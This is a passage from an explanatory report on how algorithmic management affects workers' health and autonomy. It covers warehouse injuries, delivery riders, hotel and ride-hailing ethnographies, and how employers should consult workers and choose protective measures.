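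Amazon reported that its recordable rate in US warehousing fell by 16% in 2025, though its lost-time rate did not change. Applying that fall to the unions' figure of 6.2 gives a rate of about 5.2, still some 40% above the 2024 rate at other companies' warehouses. This estimate is rough because Amazon published percentage changes and may calculate its rates differently.

Injuries also rise during sales. The unions counted 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Amazon's Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. Longer hours and extra staff would raise the count even if the risk per hour stayed the same, so an assessor should calculate weekly rates before blaming the pace. The Strategic Organizing Center says internal documents reviewed by Senate staff show that the weekly injury rate also peaks during sales.

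Official rates also leave out pain that people never report or that needs only first aid. The committee accuses Amazon's on-site first-aid staff of delaying referrals to doctors, which could keep injuries out of the count. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

Worker surveys capture some of the pain that injury rates miss. Gutelius and Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for *Pain Points* (2023). About 41% said they had been injured while working there, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion from the job. The 41% covers a worker's entire time at Amazon and includes minor injuries, so it does not contradict an annual rate of 6 per 100. Workers in pain may also have been more willing to respond.

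### Do robots make warehouses safer?

Amazon says robots reduce injuries by lifting packages and moving heavy carts. Robots can also make the work more repetitive. When a robot brings the shelves, a picker no longer walks between them, so she changes posture less often and has time for more picks.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but about 77% more minor ones. One likely explanation is that robots take over some of the most dangerous movements while people repeat the remaining ones faster. The warehouses may also have differed in other ways, so robots may not account for the whole gap.

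Employers should therefore not judge automation by severe injuries alone. How they use the time that robots save also matters. If a robot saves a picker four seconds on every item, she can use some of that time to recover, unless her employer raises her target enough to take up all of it.

### What quota laws have achieved

Relative targets are hard to reconcile with the state quota laws described earlier, which require employers to disclose each quota. If a worker's rank depends on how fast her colleagues work this week, the employer can't tell her on Monday exactly how many items will keep her out of the slowest 5%.

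California's labour commissioner fined Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas and evaluated people against their peers. The commissioner responded that the law was meant to prevent exactly that kind of system. In New York, workers got the state to investigate their warehouse after injuries there, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

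Fines and investigations show that the laws give workers some leverage, but they don't show that fewer people get hurt. To test that, researchers would need to compare the change in injury rates after a law took effect with the change at similar warehouses in other states. They would also have to check for changes in how companies report their data. In its reports for 2021, the year before California's law took effect, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category. The Strategic Organizing Center found no discernible change in the work at those sites. A researcher who compared only warehouses could mistake the effect of this reclassification for an effect of the law.

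### Delivery riders and crashes

A delay at the restaurant, like the rain in the earlier courier example, can make a delivery deadline dangerous for the rider. Suppose an app allows twelve minutes to ride four kilometres, which requires an average speed of 20 km/h. If the restaurant hands over the food three minutes late and the deadline stays the same, the rider has to average almost 27 km/h, including stops at traffic lights.

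Christie and Ward of University College London surveyed British couriers and taxi drivers and published the results in 2018. Nearly half said time pressure could make them break the speed limit, and 30% said it could make them go through a red light. About 42% had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle, and 10% reported one that injured someone, usually themselves. Christie and Ward did not measure how many of these crashes time pressure caused.

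Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, analysed 10,103 social media comments by Chinese delivery riders and interviewed 32 riders. Riders discussed time pressure most widely but largely accepted it as routine. They reacted much more strongly to penalties and to the lack of health protection. Li and colleagues conclude that pressure from delivery demands leads to penalties and then to injury risk. Their network of topics shows which problems riders mention together, so it supports that sequence only indirectly and cannot give a crash rate.

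A platform could investigate this more directly by using its own records to compare crashes per 100,000 kilometres on orders with tight and generous deadlines, adjusting for weather, traffic and time of day. It should also count how often riders are penalised for late deliveries caused by restaurants, because those penalties give riders a reason to make up the time on the road.

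## Loss of control and isolation in workers' accounts

Injury rates and pick counts measure what happens to people under algorithmic management, but not how they understand the system or respond to it. Ethnographers study this by watching people at work and talking to them at length. Their studies can show how a problem arises and when a system works differently in practice from what its settings suggest, but they are too small to show how common a problem is.

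*Working Together*, by Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025), describes a unionised hotel on the US West Coast, where the researchers spent three days observing shifts and interviewing 60 people, 37 of them room attendants. An app gives each attendant 14 rooms a day in a recommended order. Their union contract lets them ignore that order, so they press "come back later" until the app offers the room they want. This lets them plan a route and decide when to clean the hardest rooms. They would still have to answer yes to a survey asking whether software allocates their tasks. A hotel without such a contract could use the same app to dictate the order.

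A workaround does not always give workers more control. The sociologist Karen Levy interviewed US truckers about the electronic devices that log their driving hours, which became mandatory in 2017. In Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), she explains that companies sometimes encourage drivers to get around the limits on hours because they want goods to move quickly. Drivers who do so may lose rest to meet the company's deadline.

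### Rules that workers cannot see

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) is a nine-month study of Uber drivers in 2014 and 2015, based on about 1,350 items from five online forums and in-depth interviews with seven drivers. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a trip, and the app did not show them the destination or the fare until they had accepted. One driver in North Carolina complained that he might drive for 15 minutes to take someone half a mile.

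In Savannah, Georgia, a passenger paid a minimum fare of $5 for such a trip. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, leaving the driver with at most $3.20. If the whole job took 20 minutes, the driver earned at most $9.60 an hour before paying for fuel. In terms of Siegrist's model, drivers had to commit the effort before they knew the reward.

They also could not refuse requests freely, because Uber required them to accept a high share, such as 80% or 90%. If 25 of every 100 requests lose money, a driver who must accept 90 can refuse only ten, so she has to take at least 15 losing trips. She may take more than that, because the destinations are hidden and she cannot be sure which requests will lose money.

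Hiding destinations may have been justified because it can stop drivers from discriminating against passengers going to certain areas. But Uber could have kept that protection and still paid drivers for the time they spent reaching the passenger.

Ratings were just as hard to interpret. Drivers needed an average of around 4.6 out of 5 to stay on the app. A driver rated only four or five stars would fall below that average if more than 40% of passengers gave four, yet many passengers presumably thought four stars was a compliment. Drivers told Rosenblat and Stark that their ratings fell even when they worked the same way as before. Some put up signs in their cars to explain the system.

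Uber has changed its rates and rules many times since then, and drivers who post on forums may have stronger complaints than others. But hidden rules have this effect outside Uber too. In the research that Bowdler and colleagues reviewed, workers' loss of autonomy was especially great when they found the algorithm opaque.

### Nobody to appeal to

When Uber drivers questioned a decision, they wrote to support staff, who often replied with standard text. Some drivers called these staff "Uber's robots" and wrote "escalate to manager" in their messages, hoping to reach someone with authority. Rosenblat and Stark found that no one at Uber had a foreman's role of hearing complaints and negotiating.

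One Texas driver did win an appeal after Uber cut his pay for a trip by about half because the passenger said he had taken an inefficient route. He sent in video from his dashboard camera, which showed the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber restored the money. Uber already had data on the route, but the driver had to show why he took it. A driver without a camera would have had much less chance of winning.

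Records can also protect workers when someone with authority checks them. At the hotel, a guest accused staff of losing a suitcase. The front office manager used the app to find out who had handled the luggage, spoke to that worker and went back to the guest, who then found the suitcase in his car trunk. One of the Uber drivers liked having her routes logged because it stopped drivers from cheating passengers. Assessors who ask whether workers can get mistakes corrected should therefore also ask who has the authority to correct them.

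### When fixed steps replace judgement

*Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024) compares 11 logistics and healthcare establishments in Italy, France, India and South Africa, mainly through interviews. At a large South African warehouse, an app lets workers scan only 50 parcels into each cage. If the parcels are small, the cage may be half empty at that limit, and workers can see the remaining space but cannot use it. Workers also resented that the company still classed them as general labourers, although they operated scanners and forklifts and had to answer for mistakes.

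This is an unusual form of deskilling. The workers had learned to use new equipment, but they could no longer make decisions they used to make, and their pay did not reflect the new skills.

Experienced workers may feel the loss of control most. Many of the truckers Levy interviewed said that monitors in the cab made them feel like criminals or children. Drivers with millions of safe miles objected more than younger ones, who had never worked without monitors, and some of the experienced drivers left. Levy considers this perverse, since companies and regulators promote the technology as a safety measure.

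In Next Big Idea Club's *Data Driven*, Levy adds that truck crashes and deaths rose after electronic monitoring became mandatory. The rise counts against the assumption that taking decisions away from drivers must have made the roads safer. It doesn't by itself show that the devices caused crashes, since traffic and the workforce may also have changed. Levy attributes truckers' fatigue to overwork and low pay, which a logging device does not fix.

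Some employers deliberately leave room for judgement. At an Indian grocery warehouse that Rani and colleagues visited, software allocates orders at the local site, but at the central site a person allocates them using what they know about each picker. The company's software can also generate shift schedules, but managers often write the schedules themselves. In the Italian and French healthcare cases, digital tools cut the time that doctors and nurses spent on non-medical tasks and eased pressure in emergency departments. Most of those tools were voluntary pilots, so the results may not hold once hospitals make their use compulsory.

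*From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025), another study of hotel housekeeping, offers a way to predict how much discretion workers will lose, based on where the software enters the work, how uncertain the tasks are and how often they come up. For example, an app that sets the order of rooms affects an attendant all day, while one that only routes requests for light bulbs affects her occasionally.

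### Extra work to keep the records complete

The hotel attendants have to use the app to report each room's status and each broken item. One said she works with her hands, which makes it hard to stop and type a message. Others struggled with the app's English menus, and one pointed out that the hotel had not required written English when it hired her. Another did not read English well, so she had memorised that the third box on the screen was for the lamp and the fourth for the television.

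If reporting takes two minutes per room, an attendant with 14 rooms spends 28 minutes on it. The hotel pays her for those minutes, but unless it also shortens her list, she has to clean faster to make up the time. Some of the work can also take up part of her break. One attendant's phone regularly ran out of power, so she charged it over lunch, but it only reached half charge, and she wrote her rooms on paper when it died again.

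Platform workers can go unpaid for some of their work. Uber advertised that passengers could recover things they had left in a car, but it generally did not pay drivers for the time they spent returning them. Some drivers received $10 or $25, but they could not set the fee or know it in advance.

Paper systems also took time. Before the app, attendants had to fill out a three-part form to report a repair. An assessor should therefore compare the time each method takes instead of counting all data entry as a new burden.

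### Less contact with colleagues

Before hotels used such apps, attendants and the housemen who bring supplies arranged much of their work in person or by radio. Now an attendant can create a task in the app, which assigns it to a colleague. If nobody responds within 15 minutes, the app alerts a dispatcher or manager, and then more senior staff.

The app can strain relationships even between workers who see each other every day, because it makes asking a colleague for help awkward. An attendant named Yuki wanted a houseman to take away a microwave that a guest had borrowed. She spoke to him in the cafeteria instead of filing a request. He did not resolve the problem, and she was annoyed that she might have to spend time on a formal request. Spektor and colleagues suggest that filing one may have felt like telling on him.

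Platform drivers and truckers have fewer chances to meet. Uber drivers used forums to compare pay, share tricks and complain, much as other workers do in a break room. Forum members can offer information and sympathy, but they can't take over a shift or help with a difficult passenger.

The hotel study offers evidence of how contact can shrink, but it can't show how much isolation the app caused or how lonely people become. The hotel had used the app for 15 years, and the researchers did not measure support before and after it arrived. The attendants also still met each morning for a briefing, which on one day included a birthday song for a colleague, and managers helped them with badly soiled rooms.

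### How supervisors lose discretion

Software can limit a supervisor's choices as much as a worker's. Under a paper system, a hotel supervisor could decide that a late towel delivery did not matter. When an app alerts her manager to the delay, she has a reason to follow up. One housekeeping manager at the hotel pasted the same message repeatedly until an attendant replied. Supervisors also reprimanded attendants who cleaned several rooms before logging them together, because front-desk staff needed to know as soon as each room was ready.

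At an Italian postal company, route-planning software took over the checking that a site manager used to do. Rani and colleagues report that monitoring of postal workers seemed to decrease as a result, so workers are not always worse off when software takes over part of a supervisor's job.

However, workers lose something when software replaces a supervisor who could make exceptions. The hotel's dispatcher shows what such a person contributes. Most hotels let the app send out new tasks automatically, but this one has her assign them. The researchers watched her reassign rooms while she answered a stream of calls. She knew all 38 attendants on duty by voice, as well as their seniority and their sections. Some attendants, though, complained of delays and felt that she ignored their requests. She worked across several programs on a single monitor, so a second screen might help more than automation.

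### Is choice within the system real autonomy?

Many people say they like working under an algorithm. Uber advertised that drivers could be their own boss, and in a 2015 survey that the company commissioned, 85% of drivers named flexibility as a major reason for driving. In *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (2024), Lindsey Cameron, who studied ride-hailing for seven years, writes that she was surprised by how many drivers liked the work and felt they had choices. Hotel workers are divided. In two Proof News articles, a Las Vegas housekeeper says the app directs her as if she were a robot (*AI Isn’t Just Taking Jobs. It’s Transforming Them*), while another finds it useful to have her list and her supervisor within reach (*More Stress, Fewer Breaks*).

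One interpretation is that, as drivers say, they can choose when to work, stop when they like and avoid a boss who watches them. This is a real gain for someone whose alternative is a fixed shift under a bad manager.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, Cameron says a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small choice. Some drivers follow the app's suggestions, while others try to outwit it, for example by declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Cameron found that both groups came to see themselves as skilled and ended up working willingly in ways that suited the company. She calls the result a "good bad job", in which drivers have real choices, but those choices keep them online and distract them from the low pay and job insecurity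 they cannot change.

Uber's design in 2015 gives this reading some support. Drivers who tried to log off could get a message saying that demand was high and asking whether they were sure. To qualify for a guaranteed hourly rate, they typically had to accept 90% of requests and stay online for at least 50 minutes of every hour. They could decline the guarantee, but accepting it made flexible work close to a shift. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) similarly contrasts the promise of entrepreneurship that attracts people to platforms with what they experience there.

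Workers can also hold both views at once. Zha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 389 food delivery workers in China for *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing*. Workers under more algorithmic management were more likely to see it as a challenge they could benefit from, but also as a threat. Seeing it as a challenge was associated with higher well-being, and seeing it as a threat with lower well-being. Psychological resilience strengthened the link between algorithmic management and seeing it as a challenge, but did not significantly weaken the link with feeling threatened. If this holds elsewhere, resilience training will do little for workers who feel threatened by the system.

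Asking drivers whether they feel free cannot settle the dispute, because both readings predict that many will say yes. Better evidence would come from what their choices achieve:

- **Refusals.** If drivers can turn down bad trips or log off without losing pay, ratings or future work, their choice has substance. A platform's records could show this.
- **Results.** Researchers could compare the hourly earnings and rest of drivers who use different tactics, after allowing for where and when they drive. If no tactic makes a difference, the feeling of skill is partly an illusion.
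- **A change in the limits.** A platform could show destinations in advance to a randomly chosen half of its drivers. If those drivers refused many more trips and reported more control, the hidden information had been restricting them all along.
- **People who left.** Only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined Uber in 2013 were still active about a year later. Interviews with current drivers leave out many of those who disliked the work.

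On present evidence, Cameron's reading fits Uber's 2015 rules better, but it doesn't show that drivers are wrong to prefer the work to their alternatives. A job can give people more freedom than their last one and still restrict them in ways that harm them.

### Is losing control a harm in itself?

Stress research mostly treats autonomy as a means to health. On this view, an employer should worry about a restriction only if it contributes to strain, illness or injury. On another view, controlling people closely without a good reason wrongs them even if they stay well. The truckers who felt like children were making this kind of complaint. Evidence of good health would not resolve their complaint or that of the workers at the South African warehouse, who had to pass through security to use the toilet and were not paid for the time.

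Under the second view, an employer can restrict workers if it has a good reason for each restriction. That allows for the objections that every job involves taking instructions and that some people prefer not to plan their own route. A limit on driving hours has a good reason, because tired drivers can kill other people. The 50-parcel limit may have one too, but the worker who complained about it couldn't see what it was.

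The two views lead to different assessments. Suppose a warehouse finds that pickers who can see their full list of items are no less exhausted than those who cannot. An assessor who cares only about health would leave the list hidden. One who also values control would ask why the warehouse hides it, and recommend showing it unless the warehouse had a good reason.

Safety law is mainly concerned with whether a restriction harms workers' health. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights goes further by giving workers a right to conditions that respect their dignity as well as their health and safety, but it contains no guidance on assessing a picking list. There is also a practical case for asking the reason for a restriction as well as whether it harms health. Asking takes little effort, and an assessor who waits for proof of harm to health will leave some harmful restrictions in place.

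### Interview and observation methods for an assessor

An assessor can use most of these methods without academic training. Spektor and colleagues held short "intercept" interviews with people between tasks. Interviews with groups of attendants and housemen, who had little time, lasted about ten minutes, and those with other staff lasted 15 to 30. The researchers also went to the morning briefing, watched people collect their phones and carts, and took notes throughout.

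General questions such as "Do you have enough autonomy?" tend to produce general answers. It is more useful to ask people to describe the last time the system was wrong, what they did, whom they could ask and what it cost them. The assessor can then follow one task from the first instruction to the last entry and compare what happened with the log. The hotel study shows how misleading a log can be:

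| What the log might show | What attendants were doing | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Several rooms finished at the same moment | Cleaning a few rooms, then entering them together to save time | How long does each entry take? |
| A run of postponed rooms | Skipping to the room they wanted | Does the recommended order suit the building? |
| No entries for part of the afternoon | Keeping a list on paper because the phone had died | Are the devices reliable? |
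| No request for a missing pillow | Fetching it themselves because the menus were slow | Who does work that the system never counts? |

Who is present at an interview matters as much as the questions. At an Italian warehouse that Rani and colleagues studied, supervisors sat in on interviews, and the company had agreed the list of interviewees beforehand. Workers there said the technology only made suggestions and left them plenty of freedom, although a light showed them exactly which bin to use. They may have been sincere, but nobody can tell from interviews held under those conditions. An assessor should choose the interviewees, include agency staff and recent leavers, and talk to them without managers present.

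Language can also distort the results. Spektor and colleagues interviewed only in English, and the most fluent attendants spoke most in the groups. An interpreter and a few individual conversations would help less fluent attendants contribute.

Independent researchers can learn a lot from workers' online forums, but an employer that reads its workers' private discussions there adds to the surveillance it is supposed to assess. The employer should ask a union or an outside researcher to gather the concerns and pass them on without names.

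The same caution applies to workarounds. If an assessor reports that attendants log rooms in batches, managers may punish them for it. The assessor should agree beforehand that nobody will be disciplined for what the interviews reveal, and should describe each workaround alongside the problem it solves.

Spektor and colleagues sorted their notes under 36 broad headings and 206 narrower ones. A workplace assessment can use far fewer, such as hidden rules, appeals, decisions workers no longer make, extra work and contact with colleagues. Under each heading, the assessor should note which jobs and shifts the accounts come from and look for workers whose experience differed. If day-shift attendants can get a mistake corrected and night-shift attendants cannot, the app is probably the same for both, and the cause may be that nobody with authority works at night.

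## Consulting workers before the system is chosen

Workers can influence a system most before the contract is signed, while the employer can still pick another vendor, leave out the leaderboard or decide that it only needs a rota program. Once the employer has paid for a three-year licence and trained its supervisors, workers can usually influence only the settings. EU safety law also requires consultation at the planning stage, and the Nanterre court stopped a pilot that began before the consultation had ended.

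Workers also know things that the employer needs in order to choose well. Suppose a vendor's standard time is 27 seconds per pick, which gives a target of 133 picks an hour. The pickers know that a fifth of the items are in the freezer aisle, where gloves slow them to 40 seconds. Their realistic average is

$$0.8 \times 27 + 0.2 \times 40 = 29.6 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 122 picks an hour. To reach 133 anyway, they would have to do every other pick in under 24 seconds. A manager who has only seen the vendor's demonstration wouldn't know this, and might take months of missed targets for laziness. Standard times can also be unfair to particular people. Riso and colleagues describe a concern that scheduling software may discriminate against older or less able-bodied workers if its timings come from younger, fitter ones.

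### Notice, and documents that people can use

Employers should notify workers when they start to write down what they want from the software, before they invite offers. *Worker participation and representation*, a report for EU-OSHA by Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024), describes how this works at the aircraft maker Airbus. Managers first draw up a profile of the project that describes the technology, the groups of employees affected and the expected changes to their work. Committees of managers and works council members then decide together how to introduce the technology, including which devices to use and when. The profile takes little technical knowledge to write or read, and it makes managers state early what the system will do to people's jobs.

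Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that workplaces often introduce new algorithms or performance metrics "without informing trade unions" or workers. Consultation will probably delay the purchase, as employers may fear, but they need workers' help anyway. Molina and colleagues explain that somebody has to check that the data fed into an AI system are sound and that its results make sense for the job.

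Most of the table below comes from the Spanish labour ministry's list of what employers must disclose about algorithms that affect working conditions. The last row is an addition, because default settings often determine the pace of work.

| What to get from the vendor | What workers can check with it |
|---|---|
| The variables behind each score or decision, and how much each one counts | Whether helping a colleague lowers a score |
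| Error rates, training data and any audits | Whether the vendor tested the system on people and conditions like theirs |
| How far a person can depart from the system's decision | Whether a supervisor can really make an exception |
| Changes that affect how the algorithm works | Whether an update has made an earlier assessment out of date |
| Default targets, alert thresholds and gaps between tasks, and which of these the employer can change | Whether the job leaves time to rest |

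The Spanish rules require companies to give explanations that people without technical training can follow. They don't require companies to hand over source code, which few workers would need. A simple test is to give a safety representative the vendor's document and one worker's record from last week, and ask whether the record would have triggered an alert. If the representative can't work this out from the document, it is not good enough for a consultation.

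Some systems will fail this test because they are complicated, even if the vendor is hiding nothing. Jarc says many unions lack the expertise to deal with the subject. In Germany, a works council can bring in an expert at the company's expense when the employer introduces AI. The drug company Merck instead agreed with its works council to set up working groups that include employees from outside the council, and to train them.

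### Trials, limits and a right to reopen the agreement

Workers can judge a system much better once some of them have used it. Molina and colleagues describe a Danish manufacturer that wanted to allocate tasks through smartwatches. Managers and workers' representatives first agreed on a plan. A few volunteers then tested the watches and reported to management, the shop steward and the health and safety representatives. The company introduced the watches slowly on other parts of the production line, and only for workers who were willing to wear them, because some found them stressful.

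Volunteers may like gadgets more than their colleagues do, so a trial should also include some sceptics, slower workers and people on the night shift, provided they agree. The employer should promise not to use trial data for discipline and decide in advance what result would make it drop the product. Despite the Danish company's careful process, workers there knew little about what data the devices collected or how management used that data.

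The trial should lead to written limits. After an accident in 2013 trapped 22 people underground, a Swedish mining company decided to track its workers' positions over Wi-Fi. The unions accepted the safety purpose but did not want managers to time breaks or measure individual output. The resulting local agreements kept the data anonymous, except that designated supervisors could match a tag to a name in an emergency such as a fire. Such specific limits protect workers better than a promise to use tracking "responsibly", because anyone can tell whether the company has broken them.

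The unions had little formal power over the tracking system, since Swedish law leaves the choice of technology to management. They had more power over the company's semi-autonomous vehicles, because running those at night required an exception from working-time law that the unions had to approve.

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. In both countries, worker representatives protected privacy and some discretion against remote monitoring and workforce management software. They drew on different sources of power, including co-determination rights, the enforcement of data protection law and established cooperation between labour and management. Greco (2023) quotes Doellgast as calling legal rights "crucial" to giving workers a say,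 though countries can provide them in different ways.

The German company's pilot agreement on workforce analytics, as Molina and colleagues summarise it, banned using the software to monitor individual performance or behaviour. It also banned individual personnel decisions without human supervision, gave employees a way to challenge decisions, and set up a joint group of experts to evaluate the tools. Such terms seem likely to reduce stress, but the case studies describe only what the two sides agreed, not whether call handlers were less stressed afterwards.

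An agreement also needs a clause that lets either side reopen it, because a year later the vendor may add a function or the employer may raise the target. The clause should name its triggers, such as a software update that changes scores, a new use of old data or a rise in exhaustion in the next survey. It should also keep the old settings in place during the talks, because otherwise the employer has little reason to finish them. The purchase contract has to let the employer keep old settings and switch off features, or the employer may agree to switch one off and then find that it can't.

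### The OECD's experiment in three German firms

Earlier OECD surveys had linked consultation with better outcomes for workers, but firms that consult may simply be better employers. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, therefore ran an experiment in which workers from three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changes to the system's design could affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design they wanted.

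The people involved agreed on one option, which they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. According to Riso and colleagues, the structured discussions reduced conflict and produced agreement on features that helped learning, communication and productivity. Features that affected autonomy were the hardest to agree on.

The difficulty over autonomy is the most informative result for a psychosocial assessment. A manager gives up almost nothing by improving a help screen, but loses some control when workers choose the order of their tasks. If talks run short of time, the parties will probably agree on the help screen and leave the order of tasks as the vendor set it. An employer should therefore put autonomy first on the agenda.

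The experiment makes it credible that consultation can produce designs that suit both sides, at least where works councils have strong rights. It offers much weaker support for claims about health, because participants judged productivity and job quality themselves, and nobody in a simulation has to meet the target for months while injured. It also could not test whether managers keep to the agreed design when orders increase. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

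A company with many warehouses could test the effects of consultation more rigorously by choosing some sites at random, consulting workers there more thoroughly than the law requires, and comparing output, exhaustion and injuries with the other sites after a year.

### Being told and having a say

The best evidence on whether having influence protects workers comes from the Nordic survey that linked intensive algorithmic management to nearly double the stress. For *Computer in Command*, Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard (2024) surveyed union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland, mostly in warehouses and customer service. Bowdler and colleagues report 5,141 respondents and Riso and colleagues report 6,769; the smaller number may leave out people who skipped some questions.

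"Influence" here meant that employees had a real say in company decisions and that managers involved them when introducing new computer systems. "Transparency" meant that managers explained their decisions clearly. The table gives the estimated link between algorithmic management and each outcome, as Riso and colleagues reproduce it. A negative figure means that workers under more algorithmic management reported less of the outcome.

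| Outcome | Low transparency | High transparency | Low influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Workload | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Job insecurity | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Autonomy | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Trust | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Satisfaction and motivation | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.04 |

The harmful links between algorithmic management and autonomy, trust and satisfaction disappeared where employees had a lot of influence. Transparency from managers weakened those links but did not eliminate them. The difference is clearest for stress, where the link was about 45% smaller with high influence but only 18% smaller with high transparency. For workload, influence and transparency weakened the link about equally.

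This pattern makes sense. A picker who learns how the software calculates her score no longer has to guess, which removes one source of worry, but she still has 27 seconds per item. She gets more time only if somebody changes the target. The real gap may be even wider than the table shows, since managers who explain their decisions often listen as well, and some of the apparent benefit of transparency may come from the listening.

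Jensen and colleagues conclude that neither influence nor transparency prevents the rise in workload, stress and job insecurity. That is a fair reading, but influence still seems to help, since the stress figure is much smaller when influence is high. It made no visible difference to job insecurity, however, so employees who have a say in how the software works may still fear losing their jobs.

The survey questioned people only once, a common weakness. Exhausted workers may feel that nobody listens to them, which would make influence look more protective than it is. All the respondents belonged to unions in countries where unions are strong, and the think tanks that ran the survey had union support.

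Other studies point the same way but are not conclusive. Riso and colleagues describe a survey of 1,894 call-centre workers with union representation, in which those who considered their union effective reported less burnout. They also compare two car companies whose systems did similar jobs. The Belgian company imposed its system and used it mainly for control, and its workers had little autonomy and more stress. The Italian company involved workers in shaping the tools, and they gained autonomy and skills. But the Belgian workforce also had high turnover and many temporary contracts, while the Italian one was stable, so consultation can't explain all of the difference.

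### When consultation is only nominal

About 63% of firms in the OECD's employer survey say they consult workers about algorithmic management, but they mainly consult managers, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. A warehouse that asks only its shift supervisors about a new headset can truthfully say it has consulted staff, even though it hasn't asked anyone who will wear the headset. Supervisors are still worth consulting. In the same survey, 27% of managers who use these tools said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. The OECD says researchers still need to measure how well firms' safeguards, including consultation, work.

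Workers' own accounts are less favourable than the 63% figure. In the Finnish part of the Nordic survey, fewer than half were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt they could influence decisions about algorithms, according to the publisher's summary of FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024). A third of the workers Holubová surveyed had not noticed any union activity on the subject.

*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) examines a conventional workplace where managers had not set out to build a surveillance system, yet knowledge about the work still became concentrated at the centre and workers lost power. An agreement that only bans surveillance could miss this. The parties also need to discuss who may correct the system's data and who decides how to do a task when the software is wrong.

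Employers sometimes treat individual consent as a substitute for consultation. Suppose a supervisor asks 60 agency pickers at the start of a shift to sign a form agreeing to wear a tracking wristband, and all 60 sign. Since the agency decides every week whom to call back, the signatures mostly show that nobody wanted to be the one to refuse. Consent means more if people can say no without losing hours, as the Danish workers apparently could with the smartwatches. An assessor can check whether workers who declined got the same shifts the following month. Even when consent is freely given, the employer still has to negotiate the target with workers, because one picker can't opt out of a pace that the whole line has to keep.

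### Where there is no union or works council

Small firms often have nobody to negotiate for the staff, and Molina and colleagues warn that workers there may be afraid to challenge a new system. An employer can still let workers elect two or three representatives by secret ballot, including an agency worker. It can give them paid time to read the documents and talk to colleagues without a manager present. The employer should promise in writing not to penalise anyone for what they say. An outside safety adviser or a union from the same industry can supply the technical knowledge.

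The delivery platform Just Eat had no worker representatives in Spain in 2021, so it negotiated with the national union federations for the sector. Their agreement lists personal data that the algorithm may not use, such as sex and nationality, and provides for a joint committee to handle information about the algorithm. When Molina and colleagues wrote in 2024, however, workers had yet to elect the representatives the agreement depended on. National unions can negotiate good terms, but someone within the company still has to notice when it breaks them.

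When riders control the software, they may change a lot about how they work. Two Spanish delivery cooperatives, with seven and 27 workers, use an open-source program with a human dispatcher, don't penalise anyone for declining an order and limit cycling to three hours a day. Most of the riders are also members of the business and vote on how to run it. An ordinary employer is unlikely to copy that arrangement, but it could copy the three-hour limit.

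Elections may be excessive in a shop with eight staff. The owner could explain the proposed rota app at a paid meeting, then leave the room while one person collects objections without names. She could then run the app alongside the old rota for four weeks before buying it, and answer each objection in writing. She should explain any rejection, because staff will learn from her answers whether it is worth speaking up next time.

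## Choosing protective measures and checking that they work

Once workers have explained where a system is likely to hurt them, the employer has to decide what to change. Safety law requires employers to prioritize measures that remove a hazard over measures that help people endure it, so they can't simply pick the cheapest option.

### The order of prevention applied to software

For management software, the order of prevention comes down to four steps. Take the insurance call handler whose laptop marks her as idle after five minutes without typing:

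| Step | What her employer could do |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazardous function | Switch off the idle timer |
| Change its target or data | Measure the whole team's availability over a week instead |
| Limit its consequences | Show idle time only to her, and keep it out of scores and warnings |
| Train or counsel | Teach her to log a reason for each pause, or offer a stress course |

Switching off the idle timer protects a worker on every shift without relying on anyone's memory. Excluding idle time from warnings works only while every team leader, including new ones, follows the rule. A stress course leaves the hazard in place because the timer keeps running.

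Human review of automated decisions also limits consequences, and it has the same weakness. The Victorian Trades Hall Council's *Digital Work Systems Tool*, a union guide for safety representatives in the Australian state of Victoria, recommends human oversight but notes that people under time pressure may just approve what the algorithm produced.

Victorian regulations in force since 1 December 2025 rank training last among measures against psychosocial risks. Employers must eliminate these risks where reasonably practicable. Otherwise, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions*, they must reduce the risks by changing the management, systems, design, equipment or surroundings of the work. They may rely on information and training alone only if none of those changes is reasonably practicable, and if they combine training with other measures,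 it must not be the main one. The rules do not rank lowering a target above limiting discipline, since both change how the employer manages the work.

The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *VPS employer guide* (2025) explains that breaches can lead to criminal charges and a fine. The regulator's code of practice gives "setting achievable performance targets" as an example of a measure against high demands. A Victorian employer that kept an impossible target and added a resilience course would struggle to defend itself.

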